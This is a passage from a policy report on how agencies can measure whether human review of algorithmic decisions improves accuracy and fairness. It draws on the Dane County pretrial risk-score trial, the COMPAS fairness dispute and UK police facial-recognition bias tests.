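Neither method catches errors that a system makes with high confidence. A model processes a false zero as if it were real data, so a fault like Allegheny's could easily produce a wrong score with no flag. Reviewers may then check that score less closely than they would if the system didn't use flags at all. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the official agreed or disagreed with the prediction. Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree would make agreement the easier choice.

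### Counting the hours

All these measures take staff time, and an agency can work out beforehand whether it has enough. Suppose an agency's system produces 400 cases a day and each needs six minutes of review, for a total of 40 hours. If the agency has three reviewers who can each spend seven hours a day on cases, it has only 21 hours of review time. Reviewing all 400 cases would leave just over three minutes for each.

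The agency needs six reviewers. Together they have 42 hours a day, which leaves each of them 20 minutes for training, questions and anything that runs over. A blind second review of one case in ten adds four hours a day and requires a seventh reviewer, while doing this for every case requires twelve reviewers in total.

If the agency can't hire anyone, it could have its three reviewers spend the full six minutes on each of 210 cases and admit that nobody reviews the other 190. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, those 190 decisions would be solely automated. Alternatively, the agency could flag the 200 least certain cases for six minutes of review each. That would take 20 hours, leaving one hour for the other 200 cases, or 18 seconds per case.

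## Measuring whether review makes decisions more accurate

An agency that has only 18 seconds for half its cases should measure how that affects its decisions. The override rate is the figure it is most likely to have, but that rate doesn't show whether review makes decisions more accurate. If reviewers change 3 percent of outputs, the system may be right 97 percent of the time, or the reviewers may be approving outputs without reading them. A high rate doesn't show that review helps, either. Angelova and colleagues cite research on hiring in which managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires.

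### Errors removed and errors added

An agency needs to know how many errors its reviewers remove and how many they add:

errors removed = (wrong outputs × share corrected) − (right outputs × share spoiled)

A reviewer "spoils" an output by changing it from right to wrong. In an invented example, a license plate reader flags 500 cars as stolen, and 100 of the flags are wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong flags but spoils 5 percent of the 400 right ones by dismissing them. This removes 40 errors and adds 20, so errors fall from 100 to 80.

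The vendor then improves the software, and only 25 of the next 500 flags are wrong. The same reviewer, working exactly as before, removes 10 errors and adds about 24, so the total rises from 25 to about 39. Her override rate falls from 12 percent to just under 7 percent, and a manager could easily take that as good news.

The reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces only when the share of flags that are wrong is above *s* / (*c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of wrong flags she corrects and *s* is the share of correct flags she wrongly overturns. For her, that threshold is 0.05 / 0.45, or about one flag in nine. A software update can change the share of flags that are wrong, so an agency should repeat the calculation after every major update.

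The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they rarely are. With the old software, the reviewer removed 40 false flags but also 20 correct ones. If missing a stolen car were more than twice as bad as stopping an innocent driver, her review would have done more harm than good even with that software. If officers make these stops with guns drawn, as they did in Aurora, stopping an innocent driver should probably count for much more.

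Asking her to be more suspicious of the software may not help either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. The simplest mathematical model of such tasks separates skill from readiness to object. If this reviewer objects more readily but gets no better at telling right flags from wrong ones, the model predicts that she will correct 60 percent of the wrong flags and wrongly override nearly 13 percent of the right ones. With the old software, she would override almost twice as often as before but reduce total errors by only about 9, instead of 20.

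Reviewing only flagged cases also misses errors in cases that the system failed to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for American food benefits. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised that number to 27.

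An agency can estimate how many cases it missed by checking a random sample of unflagged cases, but the sample has to be large. If 50 of 9,500 unflagged cases are mistakes, a sample of 200 will contain about one of them.

### Planting errors and repeating reviews

The most direct way to measure how many AI errors reviewers correct, and how many correct outputs they spoil, is to give them test cases with known answers. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were four points off, but only 29 percent of those that were two points off. An agency that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

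The experts often noticed a problem but left their ratings unchanged. They revised their ratings in 21 percent of cases with a planted error, only slightly more than the 17 percent in cases without one. An agency should therefore score the reviewer's final decision, because spotting an error helps only if the reviewer changes the decision.

Test cases work for provable errors, such as a false match, a misread plate or a count of zero earlier abuse reports when the file shows three. They can't test whether a judge was right to release someone, because no one knows the answer in advance. Reviewers may also recognize the tests and take more care with them. The agency needs many test cases, because if a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 26 to 54 percent. It must withdraw each test before anyone acts on it, since a planted false match could otherwise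 get someone arrested.

The agency can ask a second official to redo a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's output or the first decision. The sample should include outputs that reviewers approved as well as those they overrode, or the agency will miss the errors that reviewers approved.

Blind re-review measures whether two officials agree, which doesn't establish accuracy because both may make the same mistake. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. When two Harris County magistrates decided similar cases differently, neither was necessarily wrong. The method works best if the second official can look for independent evidence.

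### The outcomes nobody sees

Later outcomes can't fully show whether decisions were accurate, because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This is called the problem of selective labels. A judge who jailed everyone would reduce recorded misconduct to zero, and the records would not show any of the unnecessary detentions as mistakes.

The problem also affects the software. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a court wants to know whether a particular defendant will miss a hearing, but a model trained on released people predicts this only for similar defendants whom a judge already thought safe to release. For example, judges might release men with violent records only when a relative promises in court to look after them. If those men then attend their hearings, a model with no information about relatives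 will learn that a violent record doesn't make a defendant more likely to miss one.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same thing happens wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. A landlord who rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have paid the rent.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing reviewers who get similar cases by chance. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. In an invented example, this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 miss court. To test a risk score, researchers remove the 20 defendants with the highest scores from the lenient judge's 90. If 8 of those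 20 missed court, the remaining 70 include 10 who did, compared with 12 of the stricter judge's 70, so using the score gives a better result. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, because every defendant counted was released.

Contraction can't show how a score would perform if it were used to release more people than the most lenient judge did. Angelova and colleagues avoided that limit by extrapolating the trend across judges. They got similar results when they instead stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated a best and worst case for the remaining defendants. All these methods need many reviewers and randomly assigned cases, so a small agency where one person handles every case can't use them, and neither can an agency that gives its hardest cases to its best reviewers.

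Researchers can also make assumptions about the missing outcomes. If several judges consistently jail the same kind of defendant, researchers may assume that those defendants would have offended if released. This may be reasonable when the judges share real expertise, but if they share a prejudice, researchers would be treating it as evidence that the judges were right.

A different assumption is that jailed and released people with the same records would have behaved alike if all had been released. It fails if the judge saw something important that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, without this kind of assumption, the data may give only a range of possible answers. An agency should publish that range even if it is very wide.

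Some agencies can choose an outcome they can observe whatever the reviewer decides. In a randomized trial in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) measured harm to children partly through later hospital visits, which hospitals record whether or not a caseworker opened a case.

### Withholding a score at random in Dane County

An agency that controls who sees the output can run a cleaner test by showing it to reviewers in a random half of cases and comparing those cases with the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* analyzed early data from such a trial of the PSA, the nine-factor pretrial tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin.

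The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In each case, a court commissioner decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond or require cash bail. The commissioner got a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even, and the software blocked printing of reports for odd-numbered cases. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that everyone in the courtroom could see the case number and so could notice a missing printout.

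Randomization gets around selective labels in a rather clever way. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people:

| | Released, arrested again | Released, not arrested again | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 150 | 600 | 250 |
| With the score | 145 | 615 | 240 |

Random assignment made the groups similar, so about the same number of people in each would have avoided arrest if released. With the score, the commissioner released 15 more of these people, which means about 15 fewer got unnecessary cash bail. We can work out this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail decisions in either group. With the score, 5 fewer releases also ended in an arrest, so it prevented about 20 errors in all.

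*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they did not see it and in just over 75 percent when they did. Someone auditing only the cases where commissioners saw the recommendation might credit the tool with agreement that would mostly have occurred without it. Commissioners set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and the tool did not significantly improve their accuracy.

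Danser, Greiner and colleagues cover the whole trial, with two years of follow-up, in their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). They found that the printouts moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

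These changes had no measurable effect on later outcomes. The share of people arrested or cited for a new crime was 28 percent with the score and 27 percent without it. Missed hearings, violent crime and days in jail did not change significantly either.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, believed that the PSA improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have." When Greiner asked him in December 2019 how he would react if it turned out to have no effect, he said, "I'd be astonished." Many agencies have no evidence about their reviewers beyond such testimony.

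The trial may have missed a small effect. With roughly 4,700 cases, chance could move the difference in new crime by about 2.5 percentage points either way. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference, a trial would need close to 30,000 people in each group, far more than most counties could enroll. Hanson also said he got better at guessing the scores he couldn't see, which would make the two groups more alike.

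The method also assumes that the score affects a defendant's behavior only through the commissioner's decision. But commissioners usually mentioned the score at the hearing, and a defendant who heard that he was high-risk might have behaved differently as a result. This probably mattered little, but an agency that repeats the trial could avoid the problem by having commissioners not mention the score at the hearing.

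Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations for the lack of effect. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change very little. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime, because choosing bail over a signature bond had so little effect on it. Measuring how well reviewers sort people therefore does not show an agency whether the decision does any good.

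### The commissioner, the score, or both

The Dane County trial tested whether software improves human decisions. An agency that already uses a score may want to know whether adding human review improves decisions, which is a separate question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

In Dane County, the score never decided bail by itself, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. When it recommended cash bail and the commissioner released the person anyway, the researchers could check whether that person was arrested again. If not, bail would have been unnecessary. When the score recommended release and the commissioner set bail, they couldn't know whether the person would have been arrested again if released, so they calculated a best and a worst case. These cases were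 only 7 to 9 percent of the total, so the range was fairly narrow.

| Comparison | Result for new crime |
|---|---|
| Commissioner with the score, against commissioner alone | No significant difference |
| Score alone, against commissioner alone | Substantially more unnecessary bail; no clear difference in releases that ended in a new crime |
| Score alone, against commissioner with the score | Similar to the comparison above |

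Whether the score alone is worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioner alone was clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that figure, the results were inconclusive, although the score alone was not found to be better at any weighting they tried. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 0.35 when only violent crimes count. The commissioner alone is therefore still clearly better if a violent crime is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. Many people would say a violent crime is far worse than that, and the trial's results are inconclusive at that weighting.

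The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which would also have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioner did. This result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now. The researchers then looked at when showing the PSA would help. It seemed worth showing only when both main scores were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. Following that rule would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

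The human did better than the tool here, while most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than theirs. That study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, by contrast, the score recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and commissioners set it in about 25 percent, so much of the human's advantage may come from where the county put its cutoff. The same scores with a more lenient cutoff might have done better. Hanson also made most of the decisions, so the result may reflect his judgment more than that of commissioners in general.

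### The record an agency needs

All of these tests require the agency to have kept the right data, which is hard even when the agency is willing, as in Dane County. The courts, the prosecutor, the jail and the staff who produced the scores all used different databases with no shared identifier, so county researchers had to match people by name and date of birth. They also lacked records of arrests in other Wisconsin counties that prosecutors there had decided not to pursue, so a released person who was arrested in one of those counties but not prosecuted would look like a successful release.

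At a minimum, an agency should record the following for every case:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| A case number that other agencies also use | Linking the decision to later events |
| The software version, the input data and the output, including for unflagged cases and withheld scores | Finding missed cases and estimating how the system would do alone |
| Whether and when the reviewer saw the output, and any judgment recorded beforehand | Measuring how far the output changed the decision |
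| The reviewer's identity and how the case reached them | Comparing reviewers with similar cases |
| The final decision, the time spent and the reason, including when the reviewer agreed | Separating review from clicking through |
| Later outcomes, with dates and sources, and a note where the decision prevented an outcome | Avoiding the mistake of counting unknown outcomes as good ones |
| Whether the case was a test or part of a blind re-review | Calculating the shares corrected and spoiled |

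Agencies can easily forget to record whether the reviewer looked at the output. In the child protection trial, workers could ignore the tool, but the researchers encouraged them to check it and write down either the score or "No Score." Without such a note, an agency can't tell whether a reviewer considered and rejected the score or never opened it.

The agency also must keep a comparison group for as long as it wants to continue testing. Dane County began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final results came out four years later. In the meantime, the county no longer had cases without a score that it could use to test the effect of any changes in the software or the mix of defendants.

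Records have to last as long as the follow-up does. In 2018, Wisconsin's courts began removing cases that ended in dismissal or acquittal from their database after two years, so researchers who request the data too late will find some of those cases missing. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to keep logs for six months, which would have covered only a quarter of Dane County's follow-up period.

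## Testing whether review makes decisions fairer

The records that show whether reviewers correct mistakes can also show whether they do so equally across groups, if the agency knows each person's group. The agency also has to define "fair." Two of the most common definitions usually conflict, so the agency can meet one while critics correctly show that it fails the other.

### Equal error rates and calibration

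A risk score has *equal error rates* if each kind of mistake is equally common in every group. Among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly labels the same share of each group high-risk, and among people who would reoffend, it wrongly labels the same share of each group low-risk.

A score is *calibrated* if it means the same thing for everyone who gets it. For example, if 60 of every 100 white defendants with a high-risk label reoffend, about 60 of every 100 Black defendants with that label do too. Sargeant and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the stated probability must also match the actual rate within each group, and note that developers rarely check this. A score of 30 percent can be right on average even if 40 percent of the people who get it in one group reoffend and only 20 percent in another.

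The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, the tool in Eric Loomis's case. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analyzed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants as higher risk but only 23 percent of the white ones. The company that made COMPAS replied, also correctly, that its higher-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants with those ratings, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white ones were arrested again.

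An invented example shows how that can happen. Each group has 100 people, and the labels are perfectly calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 50 people, 30 reoffend (60%) | 25 people, 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Low-risk label | 50 people, 10 reoffend (20%) | 75 people, 15 reoffend (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

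The base rates are only 10 points apart, at 40 percent and 30 percent. Yet among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label.

Alexandra Chouldechova, who later co-wrote the study of Allegheny's faulty child-welfare scores, showed in 2017 that this is a matter of arithmetic:

false positive rate = *t* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

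Here *t* is the share of reoffenders the tool labels high-risk, *p* is the base rate, and *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. For group A, the false positive rate is 0.75 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6, or 33 percent. If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. A tool can be calibrated and have equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or it makes no mistakes.

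The developers could make group B's error rates match group A's by giving the high-risk label to about 46 people in group B instead of 25. But only 49 percent of those people would reoffend, compared with 60 percent of the people labeled high-risk in group A, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the label.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, question the base rates because the data record arrests, not crimes. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in two neighborhoods commit another crime, but police arrest 30 of those 40 in the neighborhood they patrol heavily and 20 in the other. A score calibrated to arrests will rate people in the first neighborhood as riskier and will still pass a calibration check. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also find that common models widen the racial gap already in the COMPAS data, and that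 making the models fairer does not necessarily make them worse at predicting violent crime.

Their criticism of arrest data is convincing. But if, as they also say, there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, nobody can show that the true crime rates are equal either.

### What a reviewer can do about the conflict

A careful judge can't resolve this conflict, because it appears only in the totals and she sees one defendant at a time. To equalize the error rates in the example, she would have to require stronger evidence for group A than for group B before treating someone as high-risk. If the groups are races, that would usually be illegal discrimination. The choice between definitions belongs to whoever sets the cutoff and decides what happens to people above it.

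A judge can still reduce the number of errors. If she learns that a defendant missed court because he was in jail elsewhere, she can correct that mistake under any definition of fairness. She can also check how an old arrest was resolved and give it little weight if prosecutors dropped the case. She can't account for offenses in the less heavily patrolled neighborhood that never led to an arrest, because they aren't in anyone's file.

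She can also make a false positive less harmful. Unequal false positive rates matter much less if a high score leads to a text message about the court date than if it leads to jail.

### Testing police face searches by group

Fairness is easier to test in face searches because they don't involve predicting future crimes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the British government published in December 2025, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, and about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by sex and ethnic group.

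In 3,914 searches, the database did not contain a photo of the volunteer, so any face the software returned above its similarity threshold was a false match. The first six rows show how often the software returned false matches. The last row covers separate searches in which the database did contain a photo of the volunteer.

| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
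| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Right person found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1 percent rate for white women probably comes from a single false match. The gap between Black women and Black men was also large, and an audit that compared only ethnic groups would have missed it.

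Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches but introduced a different inequality. The software then found the right person in 98 percent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise, at least for these photos, because the software found the right person in 97 percent of searches and the remaining differences in false matches were not statistically significant.

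A false match endangers the lookalike in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory also estimated who these lookalikes would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9 percent of the top-ranked false candidates but only about 1 percent of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would be 29 percent of the false candidates and 69 percent of the arrests. If police searched for every group equally often, Black women's share of the false candidates would be 37 percent. The laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can therefore matter more than the software's bias.

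### The threshold police wanted

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent.

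This drop is much larger than the laboratory results would suggest. Perhaps most of the lost leads were false, or perhaps real police pictures are so poor that even correct matches get low scores. The forces could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads against case outcomes.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the chance of finding the right person at the police's setting at over 99 percent. In the laboratory's table, the software did that well only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. The police may therefore be using a threshold in that range, where the gaps in false matches were large.

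The Home Office relies on visual checks by operators and investigating officers to deal with this bias, and the police reissued their guidance to remind users of the checks. The laboratory tested only the software, so the government had measured the bias but had no comparable measurement of how well the checks correct it. Under the Bridges ruling, forces can't simply assume that officers will remove bias.

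By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee local forces, said this was "more by luck than design," DIGIT reports. The lack of reports is also weak evidence that there were no wrongful arrests, because forces don't always log their searches. Nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

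The data protection regulator, the ICO, could have asked about this earlier if it had known about the bias. The National Physical Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that the ICO learned of the bias only the week before the statement, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

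### Replacing the software

The government has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) and found a range of thresholds at which it identified the right person every time, with no false matches for any group. Perfect accuracy is the exception in Chouldechova's arithmetic, because a tool that makes no errors has the same error rate for every group.

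Police searches will be harder than the test searches, because the test photos were sharp, the volunteers mostly faced the camera, and the national database has about 19 million photos, roughly 100 times as many as the test. When the laboratory lowered the threshold enough to produce false matches in 5 percent of searches, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, though the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. In its *Summary* (2025) of this second test, the Home Office promises to monitor the new service in use. Monitoring is necessary because a perfect laboratory result can't show how the software handles a blurred frame from a shop camera.

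Still, better software can do more here than better reviewers. In 2020, Cognitec released the version used in the first test, and it has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police were relying on human checks to compensate for a problem that a newer algorithm might have greatly reduced.

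A favorable test result can also be weak evidence of fairness, because it may rest on very few errors and on a setting that the police can change afterwards. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) judged a live camera system "equitable" at a threshold of 55. Only three volunteers set off a false alert at that setting, even with a very large test watchlist, and three is too few to show a difference between groups. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000 photos, false alerts were more common, the differences between groups were significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable.

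### Why an even-handed reviewer leaves the ratio unchanged

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face search system produces 10 false matches in one group and 100 in another of the same size. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of the false matches in each group, 2 remain in the first group and 20 in the second.

The review has spared 88 people, 80 of them in the second group, and has cut the difference between the groups from 90 to 18. But someone in the second group is still 10 times as likely to be the victim of a false match. To leave 2 victims in each group, the reviewer would have to catch 98 percent of the second group's false matches instead of 80 percent.

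The reviewer may instead do worse with the second group. Psychologists have long found that people tend to be less accurate with faces of other races than with those of their own. If the reviewer catches only 60 percent of the false matches in the second group, 40 remain there compared with 2 in the first, and the ratio doubles to 20 to 1.

Extra review for the second group would help, but sorting people by race for a different procedure raises its own legal problems. An agency could instead require a second check of every match with a low similarity score. In the Cognitec test, all the false matches scored below 0.9, so this check would have covered them all without anyone recording a person's race. However, correct matches for Black men also scored below 0.9 more often than those for any other group. If the second reviewer rejected these matches too quickly, police would lose more correct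 leads in cases with Black male suspects.

### Overrides that widen gaps and overrides that narrow them

Real reviewers are seldom perfectly even-handed. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online volunteers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and showed some of them a risk score. Seeing the score raised the volunteers' predictions of risk more strongly for Black defendants and lowered them more strongly for white defendants. The volunteers used the same kind of score unequally, much as the Dutch participants did with predictions about teachers.

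*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019), an earlier study of the Kentucky law that recommended release without money bail, found a similar problem among real judges. The gap between Black and white defendants grew after the law took effect, partly because judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their decisions more than judges elsewhere, so white defendants benefited more even when individual judges treated Black and white defendants alike.

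In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-welfare workers reduced the racial disparity that an algorithm's score would have produced alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied four years of decisions on the county's hotline. If the score alone had decided which reports to investigate, the rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the score handled badly.

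The smaller gap in investigations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were fairer. The gap could have shrunk because workers spared families who posed no danger or because they overlooked children who needed help. The 20-point figure also comes from a simulation, since the county never based its decisions on the score alone.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, hiring and lending professionals followed fair and discriminatory AI systems about equally often. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still influenced the decisions. Choosing a fairer system therefore reduced gender bias, but adding a human overseer did not.

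The most plausible reason the results differ is that the reviewers had different amounts of information. The hotline workers knew much more than the score. Green and Chen's volunteers had little besides the score, a short profile of each defendant and their own assumptions. Kentucky's judges often decided after a phone call. The judges also had more to fear from a lenient mistake than from a harsh one, which could make them harsher toward Black defendants if they imagine a Black defendant's crime more easily than a white defendant's.

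None of these studies tested that explanation, and they measured different things: predictions, bail, investigations, hiring and loans. An agency has to check how its own staff behave, and shouldn't assume they will act like Allegheny's just because they also have access to records.

### Auditing the review by group

The audit starts with cases in which the right answer is known, such as planted errors or decisions that documents later proved wrong. For each group, the agency counts the wrong outputs its reviewers corrected and the right ones they spoiled, as it would when measuring accuracy. Here is an invented example in which software decides whether people are eligible for housing help, with 1,000 applicants in each group:

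| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 80 | 50 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 40 | 70 |
| Total overrides | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 120 |

The software is equally accurate for both groups, and reviewers override it equally often. But review cuts errors by 40 percent for group A and raises them by 20 percent for group B. A manager who compared only override rates would miss this difference.

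The agency then counts wrongful refusals separately from wrongful acceptances, because only a wrongful refusal leaves a family with nowhere to live. If the errors reviewers introduce mostly help group A and mostly hurt group B, equal error totals for the two groups would hide that difference.

The next step is to read the reasons reviewers gave for their decisions, including decisions to agree with the software. An auditor might find that reviewers cite "no fixed phone number" against Black applicants twice as often as against white applicants who also lack one. If not having a fixed number doesn't predict anything relevant, reviewers should stop counting it against any applicant. Written reasons aren't always the real ones, though, so acceptable reasons don't prove that the reviewers were fair.

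To get around this, the auditor compares similar cases, such as defendants of different races with the same score, charge and record, or invented files that are identical except for the name. Invented files make bias easier to isolate, but reviewers may guess that they are in a test. With real cases, the auditor has to choose what counts as similar. If police arrest one group more readily, matching people on past arrests treats part of the unfairness as a legitimate difference.

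A test of whether review makes decisions fairer has to compare offices as well as reviewers. In Kentucky, auditing each judge separately would have missed the part of the gap that came from differences between counties. The test should also include exceptions and cases that never reached a reviewer, since most of the remaining gap in Allegheny's housing program was among people assessed through an exception.

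An agency needs about 300 known errors in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing an 80 percent catch rate from a 70 percent one. A small police force could take years to collect that many and would have to pool its results with other forces. Until then, a finding of no significant difference may mean only that the force had too few cases to detect one.

Finally, the agency has to identify where each gap arises and who can fix it. Retraining the reviewers is the wrong remedy if the software produces 10 times as many false matches in one group, and buying new software won't help if the gap first appears after review.

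### Whether the policy itself is just

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The state would still be using a prediction to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed. Some philosophers object to this regardless of race, because it fails to treat people as responsible for their own choices. Others think it can be justified when the danger is serious. Comparing groups can't settle whether it is justified, because a court could jail harmless people at the same rate in every group.

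Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks that fairness measures can help diagnose discrimination but should not be targets. He gives the example of hiring software that scores video interviews. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested such software, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video sharply raised the score. A tool that does this equally for every group is still a bad way to choose employees. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, a disparity that no audit of a single tool would find.

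This argument can go too far. ProPublica's comparison of error rates is a large part of why people outside the courts discussed COMPAS, and Narayanan credits public pressure over bias with some real changes. For example, British police altered a tool for predicting reoffending because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. If an agency refused to count errors by group until society had decided whether pretrial detention is just, the people in its jails would be worse off.

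Many of the worst harms come from missing procedures, above all the lack of any way to appeal. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, fraud accusations were often based on flawed data. Equal error rates would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but the people accused would still have had no way to show anyone that the data was wrong.

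## Finding out whether review earns public trust

The families accused in the Dutch childcare scandal had good reason to distrust the agency that accused them. But people can also trust an agency whose review is poor, because few of them see how the review works. In experiments, people rate a court decision as fairer when they read that a human reviewed it, even if the review was brief. An agency therefore has to find out what people believe about its review as well as how much they trust it.

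### Four things that surveys mix up

"Public trust" can refer to at least four things. A housing applicant may trust the agency, accept its use of a score, think its decision about her was fair, or be willing to comply with the decision. She may do one of these without the others. She might accept scoring in general but think the agency was unfair to refuse her, or comply only because she fears losing her place on the list.

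*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use such terms interchangeably. The word "trust" appears more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about one paper in ten focuses on it.

In a 2020 British survey, University of Reading researchers asked 1,107 people about police facial recognition. They asked the same questions in a second survey, which Policing Insight reports covered 1,001 people in January 2026.

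| | 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists | 79% | almost 80% |
| Support its use in criminal investigations | 90% | 89% |
| Trust the police to use it responsibly | 63% | about 55% |

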